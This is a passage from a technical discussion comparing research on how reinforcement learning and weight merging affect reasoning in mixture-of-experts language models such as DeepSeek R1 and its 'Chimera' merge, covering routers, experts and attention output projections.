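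*Audio-DeepThinker* concludes instead that reinforcement learning mainly changes the routing. Its evidence comes from a model that reasons about sound, whose second training stage repeated the pattern of the first. In the last layer, the router changed by about 0.16% of its size and the experts by about 0.05%. The Chimera is evidence against extending this conclusion to R1, since R1's experts worked well with V3-0324's router. But the two routers may be very similar, because both come from the same base model. Klagges and colleagues don't report the distance between them separately.

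Changing the router can affect reasoning on hard problems, even if R1 didn't need such a change. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) froze every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and updated only the router in the final layer. This changed the share of competition problems that each model solved at least once in several attempts. The paper also found that the frozen model often contained a better set of experts than the one its router chose at the uncertain tokens where hard reasoning tends to go wrong.

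### Why the output-projection result is hard to compare

The Chimera seems at first to contradict Shao and Wu's proposal that reasoning depends mostly on the attention output projection, because it has V3-0324's output projections and still reasons about as well as R1. If R1's output projections had grown by 40%, as those in the dense distilled models did, the Chimera would lack that growth without obvious harm.

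The two experiments started from very different models, though. Shao and Wu copied matrices into a small, weak parent model, which left plenty of room for a useful matrix to improve it. Klagges and colleagues copied theirs into a strong chat model whose output projections had already been post-trained. An output projection could be important for reasoning and still be replaceable by one from a sibling model that had learned something similar.

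The dense models learned only by imitating worked solutions, while R1 also went through reinforcement learning. Their feed-forward weights are also organised differently. Copying all the feed-forward matrices from the distilled version into its small dense parent made the parent repeat the same few words, whereas R1's routed experts worked in V3-0324 straight away. That may be because the dense parent and its distilled version differed much more than the two DeepSeek models did, or because V3-0324's shared experts and first three layers kept the model stable.

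The measurements aren't directly comparable either. Shao and Wu used raw distances from a parent model, while Klagges and colleagues used distances per weight from a sibling model and treated the attention matrices as one group when describing the thresholds. A better comparison would start with the distance per weight between V3-Base and R1 for the output projections alone, then copy only those matrices from R1 into V3-Base and test whether it solves more problems.
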